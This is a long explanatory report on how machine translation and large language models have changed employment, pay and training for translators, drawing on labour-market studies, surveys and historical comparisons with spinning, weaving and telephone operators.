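Michigan Public warned that BLS changed how it collected and measured occupational data after 2018, so counts from before and after that year, including those in the table, are not strictly comparable. The Census Bureau began tracking the occupation only in 2020, so its 11% growth figure is measured from the first year of the pandemic, when many schools, courts and conferences had shut down and interpreters had less work. Some of the growth was probably a recovery from that drop in work.

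### The jobs that never appeared

Even a perfect count of translators would not show the effect of machine translation, because globalisation was increasing demand for translators at the same time. Pedro Llanos-Paredes and Carl Benedikt Frey, of Oxford University, tried to separate the two effects by comparing 695 local labour markets in the United States. They started from 2010, when Google released Translate as a phone app.

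The Google Translate app became available everywhere at once, but people used it more in some places than in others. Frey explains in an essay on the study that he and Llanos-Paredes measured local use by interest in Google Translate in each region. They found that jobs for translators grew more slowly where interest was higher.

A simple comparison of this kind can mislead. A city with many new immigrants may search for Google Translate more often and also hire more interpreters, which would hide any harm to translators' jobs. A city whose exporters are struggling may switch to free software and also cut its translators, which would exaggerate the harm. Llanos-Paredes and Frey therefore used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects how much people use Google Translate but has no other connection with translators' jobs. Researchers use it to isolate the variation in use that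 the local economy did not cause.

They also ran placebo regressions, which repeat the calculation where machine translation should have no effect, for example on an occupation unrelated to languages. If an effect appears there too, something other than machine translation is producing it. Both checks supported their result.

Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025), in *Lost in translation*, describe the result as a decline in translator employment in areas that adopted Google Translate more. Nationally, though, employment was growing. Frey puts the total effect at about 28,000 fewer new jobs between 2010 and 2023 than one would have expected without widespread use of the software. Adding those jobs to the BLS count for 2023 shows how large the estimate is:

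| | Jobs in 2010 | Jobs in 2023 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 58,400 | 78,300 | 34% |
| Estimated, without machine translation | 58,400 | 106,300 | 82% |

If Frey is right, machine translation prevented well over half of the growth that would otherwise have happened, and left the occupation 26% smaller than it would have been. If the 28,000 refers only to employees, that figure rises to about 35%.

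Growth of 82% in 13 years is 4.7% a year, which is fast but plausible. The OECD reports that the number of employed translators and interpreters in the US rose from around 20,000 in 2001 to more than 50,000 in 2021, which is about the same rate. They were competing with the app for half of that time.

The Financial Times finds support for the study in the national figures, where growth in the number of translators almost stopped around 2010. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between areas, because the US was also recovering from a financial crisis in 2010. It also depends on which figures one uses, since the occupation grew by 17% between 2010 and 2016 in the BLS counts that include the self-employed.

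### How far to trust the 28,000

People search for Google Translate for many reasons unrelated to paid translation, such as homework and holidays. In *Is Google Translate Replacing Translators?*, Gomes reports a similar objection from Gabriel Fairman, founder of the translation-software company wxrks, who says the study does not reflect how the industry works. Fairman sells software to that industry, but he is right that a search does not mean a translator lost a commission. Search data also leaves out companies that pay for a different system or have one built into their software.

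The study's finding can still hold despite this objection if places with more searches also use more machine translation at work. Random errors in measuring use would normally make the effect look smaller than it is.

A more serious problem is that translators can work for companies in other places. If a Seattle company replaces a translator in Ohio with free software, the searches rise in Seattle but the job disappears in Ohio, which blurs a comparison between the two places. Estimating a national total from local differences is also risky, because every area had access to Google Translate and nobody has observed a modern economy without it. The direction of the effect is therefore much better established than the figure of 28,000.

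Google's neural system arrived six years into the period, and ChatGPT only at the end of 2022. If the estimate is roughly right, a good part of the effect therefore came from the older phrase-based software, which posed little threat to professional translators on quality.

Llanos-Paredes and Frey also studied demand for foreign-language skills in jobs other than translation. They found that better machine translation reduced demand for all five languages they studied: Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French and German. Frey says the evidence comes from millions of job advertisements, and that the drop was smaller in IT and engineering. He takes this as a sign that technical jobs still need people who can handle complex conversations in another language.

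This may affect more people than the loss of translators' jobs, since far more workers use a second language at work than translate for a living. But a hotel that stops asking for Spanish still hires a receptionist, so the number of jobs stays the same, while bilingual applicants lose an advantage over the others.

### Freelancers after Google's neural system and ChatGPT

Freelance work on online marketplaces, where clients hire for single projects, reacts faster than ordinary employment because clients can stop hiring at any time. The sites also record every sale.

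*AI-Driven Human Task Substitution*, a study by researchers at the business school INSEAD, compares the effects of two shocks on one large marketplace. It uses sales from 2016 and 2017 to study Google's switch to neural translation, and sales from 2022 and 2023 to study the release of ChatGPT. The study uses a difference-in-differences method for both shocks. It separates regular translation from "transcreation", in which the translator adapts a text such as an advertising slogan to work in another culture.

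Google's neural system substantially reduced demand for regular translation but had no detectable effect on creative translation (transcreation). ChatGPT reduced demand for both, and by considerably more. In 2018 a translator could reasonably have concluded from experience that creative work was safe. By 2023 that conclusion was wrong, although the work itself had not changed.

*Does AI Replace Labor (yet)?*, which appears to be an earlier version of the research, reports that sales fell considerably for the languages that Google's neural system could translate. *AI-Driven Labor Substitution*, another earlier version, adds that sales fell both across the whole market and for individual translators, so the fall was not just due to people leaving the site. Its evidence on ChatGPT came only from question-and-answer forums. The later version uses actual sales, which makes it much more convincing.

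In *AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?*, Qiao, Rui and Xiong followed individual freelancers on a platform with clients and workers in more than 180 countries. For comparison, they chose people who design buildings and other construction projects, because ChatGPT hardly affected that group. They matched each translator with a construction designer who had similar experience, prices and ratings, for a total of 2,276 people. Then they compared May to October 2022 with January to October 2023.

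By one estimate, ChatGPT reduced the number of translation jobs each translator accepted by 9.0%, and translators' earnings from those jobs by 29.7%. The reduction in jobs grew from about 7% in January 2023 to about 12% in September, perhaps because clients needed time to find out whether they could do without a translator.

Other methods gave smaller effects. When Qiao and colleagues allowed each market to have its own trend, the falls were 6.2% in jobs and 24.2% in earnings. When they built the comparison group differently, the falls were 5.4% and 15.5%.

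The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. Most freelancers on the platform worked only occasionally, and translators had a new translation job in only about 19% of the months in the data. The count for every other month was zero. Qiao and colleagues used logarithms, and zero has no logarithm, so they must have added a number to each figure first. If they added one, as researchers usually do, the 9.0% is a fall in "jobs plus one", and the fall in jobs was larger. The percentage for earnings has a similar problem.

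The comparison group raises another doubt. Qiao and colleagues repeated the exercise for 11 more kinds of freelance work, and most of them seemed to gain a lot from ChatGPT. Photographers' jobs rose by 24% relative to construction designers', and their earnings nearly tripled. A chatbot is unlikely to have done that within a year. More likely, construction designers were losing work for other reasons, which made the other groups' results look better than they were. In that case the study understates the damage to translators, because it compares them with a group that was also losing work.

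Experienced translators lost more work than less experienced ones. Those who had done more jobs than the median before ChatGPT accepted about 14% fewer afterwards, compared with 4% fewer for the rest. Qiao and colleagues suggest that experience no longer brought translators much extra work, or that experienced translators foresaw the decline and left. Part of the difference may also be because freelancers who rarely had work could not lose much of it.

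Work also fell in a category that combined interpreting with language teaching. Freelancers accepted 7% fewer jobs each, and clients filled about 18% fewer jobs in total.

Advertisements for new translation projects on the main online marketplaces fell much more, by almost 50% in the two years after ChatGPT's release, according to Oxford's Online Labour Index, cited by the Financial Times. This figure covers a longer period than Qiao and colleagues' study and measures the whole market instead of each remaining freelancer. But it has no comparison group, so it includes any general decline in online freelancing.

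### When better AI stops helping

Qiao and colleagues found that web developers on the platform they studied accepted 6.4% more jobs after ChatGPT's release, while translators accepted fewer. They explain the difference with a model in which the same improvement in AI first helps an occupation and later hurts it.

Let a be the share of a job's tasks that AI can do, from 0 to 1. AI has two effects as a rises. It saves the translator work, so the cost of doing a job falls from c to (1 − a)c. It also lets some clients manage without a translator, which reduces the market's potential, S(a). Each translator knows that the price falls as the total number of jobs on offer rises:

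price = S(a) − b × total number of jobs

With n identical translators, each choosing how many jobs to take while the others do the same, each ends up with

q = [S(a) − (1 − a)c] ÷ [b(n + 1)]

A small improvement in AI lowers the cost at the rate c and shrinks the market at the rate S(a) falls. As long as the saving is larger, translators get more jobs and more profit. Qiao and colleagues assume that clients leave slowly at first and then faster. The two effects eventually become equal at what they call the inflection point, and every improvement in AI after that hurts translators.

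An example with invented numbers shows the pattern. Take nine translators, with c = 40, b = 1 and S(a) = 100 − 80a²:

| Share of tasks AI can do | Price of a job | Cost of a job | Jobs per translator | Profit per translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46 | 40 | 6 | 36 |
| 25% | 36.5 | 30 | 6.5 | 42.25 |
| 50% | 26 | 20 | 6 | 36 |
| 75% | 14.5 | 10 | 4.5 | 20.25 |
| 100% | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The turning point here comes when AI can do 25% of the tasks. When it can do half of them, translators have exactly as many jobs and as much profit as before it existed. An economist who checked then would report no harm, even though the occupation was already declining.

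To test the idea, Qiao and colleagues separately estimated the effects of the original ChatGPT and the March 2023 GPT-4 version. If they are right, a market that has started losing from better AI should not start gaining again, and none of the 13 markets did. Translators lost about 7% of their jobs after the first release and about another 2% after the second. Financial planners gained from the first and lost a little from the second.

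This is a weak test because only the three markets that were losing after the first release could have contradicted the prediction. The second release also came less than four months after the first, so some of the later losses may have happened because clients were still getting used to the original ChatGPT.

The model's main conclusion, that there is a single turning point, also follows from its assumption that clients leave faster and faster as AI improves. Without that assumption, there need not be a single turning point. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that the model cannot predict where the turning point is for any occupation, so a web developer cannot use it to find out how long favorable conditions will last.

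The evidence suggests that machine translation started reducing work for translators well before 2023. Google's neural system was already reducing routine freelance translation in 2016 and 2017, and if Llanos-Paredes and Frey are right, machine translation was eliminating jobs even earlier. The growth that reassured people in 2023 was probably due to globalisation, with AI contributing little.

### Evidence from outside the United States

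Most of this research uses American data or global websites. *Not lost in translation*, a study for the OECD by Borgonovi, Hervé and Seitz (2023), looked at online job vacancies for language professionals in ten countries between 2015 and 2019. Demand stayed roughly constant, although Google introduced its neural translation system during that time. The OECD concluded that advances in machine translation had not replaced the work of language professionals in those years.

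The data do not fully support that conclusion. The study had no comparison group, and the American results suggest that demand might have grown even without machine translation. Vacancies are also mostly for employees, whereas many translators are freelancers who find work without an advertised vacancy.

Lightcast, the company that supplied the vacancy figures, nevertheless presented them as good news in *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* (2023), in which one of its economists said that translators "aren't being replaced by AI". The article was published in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, but the data ended three years before that release.

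More recent figures for China come from an industry report that the Translators Association of China published in April 2026. *更智能更专业 翻译行业迎“智变”* (Yu and Li, 2026), a news agency article on the report, puts the number of people in translation in 2025 at 6.867 million and the industry's output at 70.12 billion yuan. According to *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (Fan, 2026), the number of people had grown by 0.9% but output had fallen.

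The headcount is a poor measure of jobs. Output per person was about 10,200 yuan for the year, far too little to live on. Most of the 6.867 million people must translate only occasionally, or work for organisations whose translation is not included in the output figure. They would still be counted long after losing most of their translation work.

Peng Tianyang, who runs a translation school in Beijing and presented the figures, warned against too much pessimism about the fall in output. According to Fan, he pointed out that the statistics exclude technology companies that have started selling AI translation. This is a good reason to think that customers are buying as much translation as before, but money that moves from translation agencies to software companies pays for fewer translators.

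Chinese firms now deliver nearly 30% of translation projects by machine alone, and about 40% as machine translation that a person has corrected. Yu and Li report that AI is clearly replacing people in junior posts, while experienced translators who can handle difficult material have become harder to find. But on the freelance platform that Qiao and colleagues studied, experienced translators lost more. Both findings may be right, since a Chinese agency still needs somebody senior to check the machine translation, while a client on a freelance website can stop hiring.

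## What happened to translators' work and pay?

Translation agencies now give many freelancers machine translations to correct, and pay them much less than they used to pay for translating from scratch. Translators who check carefully say they cannot work fast enough to make up the difference. Employees seem to have lost less, and some specialists have kept their rates. Customers have gained a lot, including many who would never have hired a translator.

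### How post-editing works

Agencies act as middlemen between clients and freelance translators. They used to send freelancers the original text and pay by the word, or by the minute of video for subtitles. Now they often run the text through machine translation software first, and the freelancer checks the result against the original and corrects the mistakes. Agencies pay a lower rate for this work, called post-editing, because they expect it to take much less time than translating.

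In June 2026 the Financial Times reported how much some agencies had cut translators' rates. Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles from English into Czech, said one big agency cut the rate it offered from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it switched to post-editing. Another translator, who works on legal, financial and academic texts, said agencies in her field had cut their per-word rates by about half.

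A freelancer's hourly income is her rate multiplied by the amount of work she finishes in an hour. Suppose a subtitler working from scratch gets through six minutes of video an hour. At $5 a minute, she earns $30. At $1.50, she has to finish 20 minutes of video an hour to earn the same, which leaves her three minutes to work on each minute of video instead of ten. Similarly, when a translator's rate per word halves, she has to work twice as fast to earn the same. Merchants paid handloom weavers by the piece too, and the weavers also worked more as the rate fell.

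Chinese agencies have made similar changes. *年轻译员的窄路* (2026), an article about young translators from the Chinese business news site Huxiu, interviews Pan Ting, who translates patents in her spare time. Since 2024 her agencies have repeatedly cut rates, by 5 to 15 yuan per thousand characters each time, and some have stopped paying for repeated words. Many now send her an AI draft to correct, which takes about as much work as a new translation but pays less. She says AI doesn't always work well, but it gives customers an argument for paying less.

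Many translators do little or no post-editing. *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026) compares several surveys of translators. In a 2025 UK survey, post-editing made up 23.5% of respondents' work on average, but more than half for nearly a fifth of them. In a 2022 French survey, 57% of respondents refused to do any post-editing, because they found it dull or badly paid. Translators who depend on agencies probably do more of it than these figures suggest.

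The work of correcting machine translations may also be temporary. The Financial Times was told that more companies are satisfied with the machine's version and have stopped paying anyone to correct it.

### Does a machine's draft save time?

An experiment suggests that it does, even with AI models that are now out of date. For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) recruited 300 professional translators on freelance websites to translate short texts from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. He randomly assigned them either to work alone or to use one of 13 large language models. Three experienced translators graded each translation on a seven-point scale.

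People took just over ten minutes per text working alone and just under seven with AI, a saving of 31%. The average grade rose from 4.51 to 4.71, though the increase could be due to chance. Each tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model cut the time by a further 12.3% and raised the grade by 0.25 points, so current models would probably save more time than those in the experiment.

Mark Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese in Taiwan, told the Financial Times that to check a machine translation thoroughly, he has to read the original and the translation at the same time and question both. He called this "two or three times harder than pure translation work".

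Merali and Rawson may both be right, because they are talking about different standards of work. Merali paid a bonus for translations that scored at least 6, and the average translation fell well short of that with or without AI. No one was going to rely on these translations to sign a contract or take medicine. A translator who has to find every mistake doesn't know which sentences contain one, so she has to read all of them in both languages, even if a better machine makes fewer mistakes.

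The table shows how the reported rate cuts would affect hourly income if post-editing saved as much time as AI did in Merali's experiment, and if it saved no time.

| Rate cut | Speed needed to keep the same hourly income | Hourly income with Merali's time saving | Hourly income with no time saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (legal and financial texts) | 2 times | 27% lower | 50% lower |
| 70% (subtitles) | 3.3 times | 56% lower | 70% lower |

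At the speeds measured in Merali's experiment, translators could have taken a 31% rate cut and still earned the same per hour. Agencies cut rates by much more. The experiment kept the payment for each text the same, so translators who worked faster earned more per minute. Whether AI raises or lowers a translator's income therefore depends on who sets the rate as well as how much time AI saves.

This may be why translators can dislike post-editing and still use AI. *More than a third of translators see their turnover decline* (The Brussels Times, 2025) reports a 2025 survey of 114 members of the Belgian translators' association, 85% of whom used AI themselves. The 19 professional translators interviewed for *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (Chechelnitsky, Gururaja and colleagues, 2026) tended to favour such tools, as long as a trained translator was in charge of them. *Sociotechnical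 Effects of Machine Translation* (Moorkens, Way and Lankford, 2024) also concludes that translators object less to the technology than to how agencies impose it, pay poorly for the work and split it into repetitive fragments.

### What the pay data show

The median American translator or interpreter earned $57,090 a year in May 2023, above the median of $48,060 for all workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Three years later, the Financial Times found that translators' typical wages were, for the first time, consistently below the average for the whole economy.

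The two comparisons may use different measures of pay. The median is the pay of the worker in the middle. The mean, which is what people usually call the average, is higher because a small number of workers earn far more than the rest. In May 2023 the mean for all American workers was $65,470, so the median translator already earned less than the mean but more than the median worker. If the Financial Times used the mean, both findings could be true without any fall in translators' pay.

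Translators' pay does seem to have fallen relative to the average, though, with the Financial Times also reporting a peak around 2010 and a decline since. Translators may still be able to buy as much as before, because their relative pay also falls when other people's pay grows faster. The typical wage also falls if lower-paid translators replace experienced ones who leave, even if no individual takes a pay cut.

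Like the employee counts, both sets of pay figures include interpreters and leave out freelancers, so they are probably poor evidence about people like Čermoch. Qiao and colleagues' study of freelancers' earnings after ChatGPT's release is better evidence about them.

AI is not the only reason translators earn less. VdÜ (2026), the German association of literary translators, reports that the average fee per page rose by 2.9% between 2020 and 2023, while money lost almost 17% of its purchasing power. Real fees therefore fell by between 12% and 15%. ChatGPT came out only towards the end of that period, and VdÜ says that real fees had already been falling for decades.

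### What translators report

Surveys cover freelancers, whom the official pay data miss. The best known is the January 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British association. The European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024) reports that 36% of translators had lost work because of generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced the value of their income.

The society had 12,500 members and received 787 responses, including some from non-members. The survey was open to most kinds of author, from novelists to illustrators, and the 36% describes only the translators who responded. Chechelnitsky and colleagues later cited the survey as if all 787 respondents were translators.

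The Belgian survey found less damage. CBTI-BKVT's *Enquête sur l'impact des nouvelles technologies sur les métiers de la traduction* (2025) compares members' turnover in 2024 with the year before. Turnover was stable for 31.6%, higher for slightly less than a third and lower for slightly more than a third. Many trades might show a similar split in an ordinary year. However, the survey doesn't cover 2025 or 2026, and turnover can hold steady because people work longer hours.

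Freelancers have become much more pessimistic about the future. In the 2026 European Language Industry Survey, only 41% of freelance translators thought they could make a living in the long run, compared with 64% three years earlier, according to Lara Translate, an AI translation service. Bowker and Rodrigues surveyed members of Quebec's professional association in late 2025 and found that 29.4% were thinking of leaving the profession because of AI and another 17.8% were undecided.

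None of these surveys used a random sample. In Quebec, about 2,750 association members received an invitation and 175 finished the questionnaire, which took around 40 minutes. People who are angry about AI may be more willing to spend that long on it, which would make the results more negative than they should be. But translators who have stopped translating have probably left the association too, so the surveys miss some of the people who lost the most. It is hard to say which error is larger.

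Many translators like the work enough to tolerate poor conditions. In *Love's labour's found?*, Penet, Walker and Lambert (2026) analysed 216 British freelance translators' responses to an October 2023 survey. The translators were very dissatisfied with their earnings and prospects, yet most still found the work fulfilling. Penet and colleagues worry that this fulfilment hides how bad conditions have become. It may also have allowed agencies to cut rates further than they could have if people became translators only for the money.

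### Why experienced translators left

Post-editing removes much of what translators enjoyed. Čermoch told the Financial Times that the work had lost all the parts he loved and had become "boring and bland and lifeless". Many experienced translators refuse to do it, and as they leave the market, people with less skill and experience replace them.

The Financial Times calls this de-skilling. Something similar happened to the inventory clerks in Autor and Thompson's study, whose pay fell after computers took over the skilled part of their job. De-skilling also fits Merali's comparison of more and less powerful models, in which each tenfold increase in computing saved slower translators 21.1% of their time and faster ones only 4.9%. If AI helps weaker translators most, good ones can't charge as much extra for their skill.

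But Merali measured skill by how quickly people finished a first text without AI, so a careful translator who takes her time would count as low-skilled. His experiment shows that AI narrows differences in speed, which is not quite the same as replacing expertise.

Post-editing, as Rawson describes it, also doesn't sound like unskilled work. Somebody checking a contract properly needs to understand it as well as somebody translating it. But a client who cannot read the translation cannot tell a careful check from a careless one, so careful translators have trouble charging more. Agencies may therefore be able to pay for post-editing as if it were simple work, even when it is difficult to do well. Translators with direct clients or other income could refuse those terms, and they were often experienced.

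### Why beginners lost their training work

Huxiu interviewed Anna, the founder of a small Chinese translation company. She became a freelancer in about 2012, charging 70 yuan per thousand characters for translation from English and about 2,000 yuan for a day of interpreting. These rates were low at the time, but there was so much work that she earned over 200,000 yuan in her first year. Within a few years she had her own clients and charged several times as much for the best jobs in written translation.

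Beginners can hardly get started as translators any more, according to Huxiu. Offers of 30 or 40 yuan per thousand characters are common for simple work, and clients with important work want translators with years of experience. Beginners cannot get that experience because nobody will hire them without it. Huxiu spoke to only four people. They also blame the pandemic and the departure of foreign companies from China, so AI is not the only cause.

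The problem is similar in Canada. Bowker and Rodrigues explain that trainees used to learn on general, straightforward texts, which clients now increasingly give to AI. A trainee may also be worse than the machine at first, so an employer has to pay for her mistakes and hope she stays. Of the 48 translators in their survey who could supervise students, 13 were no longer willing to because of AI, another 10 were less willing, and seven were more willing. These numbers are small, but the official qualification for translators in Quebec requires a degree with a work placement, so even a modest shortage of supervisors could keep people from qualifying.

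Fewer people are also trying to become translators. Bowker and Rodrigues report falling enrolment in Canadian translation programmes, and CIOL's *The Landscape for Linguists in 2026* (2026), a presentation by a British association of language professionals, says some university language departments are closing. Part of this decline began in British schools, where fewer pupils study languages.

A shrinking trade does less harm when few beginners join it than when it keeps recruiting, as handloom weaving did. But agencies still want experienced people to check difficult work, and today's experienced translators learned on the simple texts that machines now translate. Nearly half of the respondents in Quebec had been in the profession for more than 20 years, and only 2% for two years or less. If the profession as a whole has a similar mix, clients who still want a person to check translations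 may struggle to find one when the most experienced translators retire.

### Which specialisms held up

Medical translation has done comparatively well. Anna now concentrates on it, because drug approvals, foreign inspections and academic conferences still need professionals. Her company has taken in 600,000 to 700,000 yuan a year since 2023, compared with 700,000 to 800,000 before the pandemic. She can charge her own clients 8,000 yuan for a full day of interpreting, more than twice her rate a decade ago, although she is much more experienced now.

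She used to get 350 to 500 yuan per thousand characters for the best jobs in written translation. Such jobs have become rare, and most clients will now pay only 150 to 200 yuan or less. She estimates that AI can do 95% of ordinary written translation, and her company has almost stopped taking the cheaper jobs.

Confidential work has also held up better. Pan Ting will not rely on AI to translate patents because they contain technical secrets and the originals often have mistakes that somebody needs to notice. Moorkens and colleagues suggest that a text needs more human work if it is more valuable, if people will read it for longer, or if a mistake could do more harm. The market seems to be dividing roughly along these lines, with demand for good translators at the top and falling rates below.

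The evidence on entertainment is less clear. Bowker and Rodrigues report that the 2026 European survey found more business in this sector, while Moorkens and colleagues count subtitling among the fields that badly paid post-editing has hit hardest. Both can be true, since the amount of video that needs subtitles can grow while the payment per minute falls.

Translators often hear that they should specialise, and many are trying to. This is good advice for one translator, but a niche that pays well because few people can do the work will pay less if thousands of generalists move into it. CIOL also lists growing roles outside translation, such as advising companies on foreign cultures and managing the risks of AI-written text, but gives no figures for how many people have found such work.

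### Why software developers have fared better

AI also writes computer code, but the Financial Times found that experienced software developers often liked how it had changed their work. They spent less time typing code and more time deciding what to build and coordinating people and AI agents. AI seemed to make experienced developers more productive, while in translation it reduced the value of experience.

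The Financial Times attributes this to which part of each job was automated. AI took over the routine work of typing code, and developers kept the more creative work of solving problems. Machine translation took over the creative part of a translator's job, finding the right way to express a meaning in another language, and left translators to check the output. In both occupations, automation also threatened beginners, who used to do much of the routine work.

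This distinction is useful but probably too simple. Writing code involves a lot of problem-solving, and developers whose main task becomes checking what AI has written may end up with the same complaints as translators. How people are paid also matters. An agency can halve a freelancer's per-word rate on its next order, while an employer cannot easily halve a developer's salary because she now finishes a program in half the time.

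### Who gained

The clearest evidence of gains comes from the online marketplace eBay. In 2014 it introduced its own machine translation system, which helped buyers search and read listings in their own language. *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* (2019), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Xiang Hui and Meng Liu, found that the system raised exports on the site by 10.9%.

That is a large effect for software that predated neural machine translation, though trade beyond this one website might not grow as much. Very few of these sales can have taken work from translators, because nobody would pay a professional to translate the listing for a second-hand camera. The same is true of many other uses of free translation. Moorkens and colleagues cite more than a billion users of Google Translate's Android app, and describe how machine translation can save lives in emergencies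 when no interpreter is available.

Companies that used to pay for translation have gained more directly from lower prices. Some of that gain is money that used to go to translators, and agencies may have kept part of the savings, since they can pay freelancers less without charging clients less. Clients who save money by skipping a proper check of the translation also take on more risk.

Speakers of widely used languages have probably gained most. Weber (2020), in *The 2020s political economy of machine translation*, expected machine translation to do for the exchange of ideas what container shipping did for goods, but warned that it would lower some barriers much more than others. Systems learn from existing translations, which are plentiful for English and Spanish but scarce for most of the world's 7,000 or so languages. Some of these gaps have since closed. For a growing number of non-European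 languages, including Arabic and Chinese, CIOL now thinks it is probably wrong to tell clients that AI performs badly. Judging by the 2025 translation contest, the gap remained for Maasai.

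## How long did it take for a working machine to cost jobs?

It took between about a year and nearly half a century, depending on which machine one starts from and which workers one counts. The table gives the dates for hand spinning, handloom weaving and translation. It also includes American telephone operators, whose case is much better documented because *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) traced it city by city. A question mark marks an uncertain date.

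| Work | First working machine | General use | First clear fall in pay | First clear fall in employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand spinning | 1764 | Cotton 1790s (?), all fibres by the 1830s | Disputed | 1780s or 1790s (?) |
| Handloom weaving | 1780s, practical from about 1804 | 1820s to 1830s | 1800s (?), clear by 1815 | 1830s |
| Translation (US and online) | 2006, neural from 2016 | 2010s (?) | About 2010 relative to other workers (?), 2023 for freelancers | 2016–17 for some freelancers, 2024 in the official count |
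| Telephone operating (US) | 1889, first used by AT&T in 1919 | 1930s | None found | 1920s, city by city |

The dates for spinning are the least certain. *The Steam Revolution* (2021) reports that the price of a pound of fine cotton yarn fell from 38 shillings in 1786 to 9.5 in 1800, so machines must have been common in cotton spinning by the 1790s. Wool and flax spinning were mechanized later. Schneider dates the first job losses to the 1780s, but Eden's survey found few places short of work for women as late as 1797. Historians also disagree about what happened to spinners' pay.

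The length of the delay also depends on the starting date. The number of handloom weavers began to fall nearly 50 years after Cartwright patented his power loom, but less than 30 years after other inventors made it practical. The official count of American translators fell 18 years after Google Translate appeared and eight years after its neural version did.

Weavers' pay fell about 25 years before their numbers did, although the power loom did not cause the early part of the fall in pay. Translators' pay may also have fallen first, since it peaked relative to other Americans' pay around 2010. Telephone operators lost their jobs without any measurable fall in wages beforehand. This may be partly because weavers and freelance translators on piece rates could keep working by accepting less, so their pay could fall before their jobs disappeared, while operators worked for companies that set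 a date for eliminating their jobs.

### Expensive machines and scarce power

Early machines were often worse value than the people they could replace. The first power looms lost money. AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, began testing mechanical switching in 1902, but the equipment cost more and performed worse than human operators.

Steam engines also improved slowly. James Watt patented his in 1769, and *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) reports that it needed less than half as much coal as earlier engines for the same power. High-pressure engines later cut coal use by more than half once more, but they needed better boilers, and textile mills could not run them economically until the early 1840s.

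In 1830 Britain had only about 160,000 horsepower of steam engines, according to Crafts. The Economist compares this to 1,000 modern cars and describes it as all the power in use in the country, but Crafts's figure covers only steam, and water supplied about as much again. Steam engines made up about 1.5% of the country's capital. Even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power, and farming used hardly any.

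This scarcity of power probably did less to protect spinners and weavers than people assume. Workers cranked the jenny by hand, and the water frame ran on water. Mill owners did run short of good sites. By the late eighteenth century, businesses had occupied nearly all the usable water around the main industrial towns, and those in two northern counties were spending £10,000 a year on lawsuits over it, according to *The Steam Revolution*. But between 1800 and the late 1830s, the number of power looms in Britain rose from almost none to 100,000 while the cost of steam power in Manchester hardly fell, so better looms must have mattered more than cheaper power.

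Crafts finds that steam made its largest contribution to British productivity about 80 years after Watt's engine, and that electricity took about 40 years to do the same in America. These delays measure how long a technology took to speed up a whole economy, though people sometimes quote them as if they applied to jobs. Job losses can come earlier, as when hand spinning disappeared before steam had much effect on growth.

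The Economist argues more broadly that new technology has always destroyed jobs slowly. It infers this from the economist Robert Gordon's finding that output per person in the world's leading economy has never grown by more than about 2.5% a year since 1300. That may be true of the total number of jobs. But British output per worker grew by less than 0.4% a year during most of the decades in which hundreds of thousands of women lost their spinning work, so slow growth does not rule out heavy job losses in a single occupation.

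### Rebuilding the factory

A machine's effects may also be delayed until the things around it change. The best-known example is the economic historian Paul David's account of electric motors. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) summarises and extends that account.

In a factory that ran on steam or water, one large engine or wheel turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines. Separate electric motors replaced this system between 1880 and 1930, according to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983). At first, many owners just added a few motors to the equipment they had, each turning a section of shaft that drove a group of machines. This saved little because the building and the order of work stayed the same, but owners had no reason to scrap a factory that still worked.

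The larger gains came from giving every machine its own motor. The factory no longer needed heavy shafts or walls strong enough to hold them, so it could be a light, single-storey building. Managers could place the machines in the order the work passed through them and alter one department without stopping the rest. Electricity's share of the power used in American manufacturing rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Manufacturing productivity, measured as output relative to the labour and capital used, had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades. In the 1920s it grew by more than 5% a year.

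The surge had other causes besides new layouts. Electricity became much cheaper after about 1914, and the end of mass immigration from Europe made labour expensive. Relative to prices, hourly industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. David and Wright themselves say that technology alone cannot explain the surge.

AT&T wanted to automate only one task, connecting telephone calls, but it had to reorganise to do so. Operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard, and the company had built its equipment, prices, accounts and billing around the operators. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) argues that this is why AT&T did not put the automatic switch, invented in 1889, into service until 1919. Before an exchange could change over, the local company usually spent two or three years getting regulators'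 approval, distributing telephones with dials and printing new directories.

After 1919 the main obstacle was the size of the market. An exchange with N subscribers has N(N − 1)/2 possible connections, or 4,950 for 100 subscribers and almost 50 million for 10,000. Operators became much more expensive as a network grew, so machines paid off in cities long before they did in small towns. Dials served 32% of the telephones in AT&T's system by 1930 and 60% by 1940. The last manual exchange, on an island off California, closed in 1978.

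Some inventions need no such reorganisation. Feigenbaum and Gross give the example of hybrid seed corn. Farmers adopted it quickly where it suited local conditions because they could grow it much as they had grown ordinary corn. Freelance translation is more like seed corn than the telephone exchange. The client sends out one text and gets another back, so software can replace the freelancer without changing the rest of the business. This may be why freelancers seem to have lost work before employees did.

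### What protected translators

People still do some translation because companies fear serious mistakes. The language-learning company Duolingo cut about 10% of its contractors around the start of 2024, partly because of AI, including translators on its less popular courses. But its head, Luis von Ahn, said in an article by the US public radio network NPR, republished by Michigan Public, that people still translated every button in the app, such as "quit" or "purchase now", because a mistake there would be too serious. This protects translators' work only where an error would be serious, which may be a small part of all translation, and the protection weakens as machines make fewer errors.

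The law protects some work too. Bridget Hylak of the American Translators Association told NPR in the same article that Title VI of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 obliges bodies such as courts and schools to provide language services. The Act mentions national origin but not language, so the obligation depends on how courts and officials interpret it. The obligation is also to serve people who don't speak English, so if officials come to accept machine translation as adequate, a school could meet it with software instead of a translator. For now the rule probably helps interpreters more than translators, since much of the work in courts and schools is spoken.

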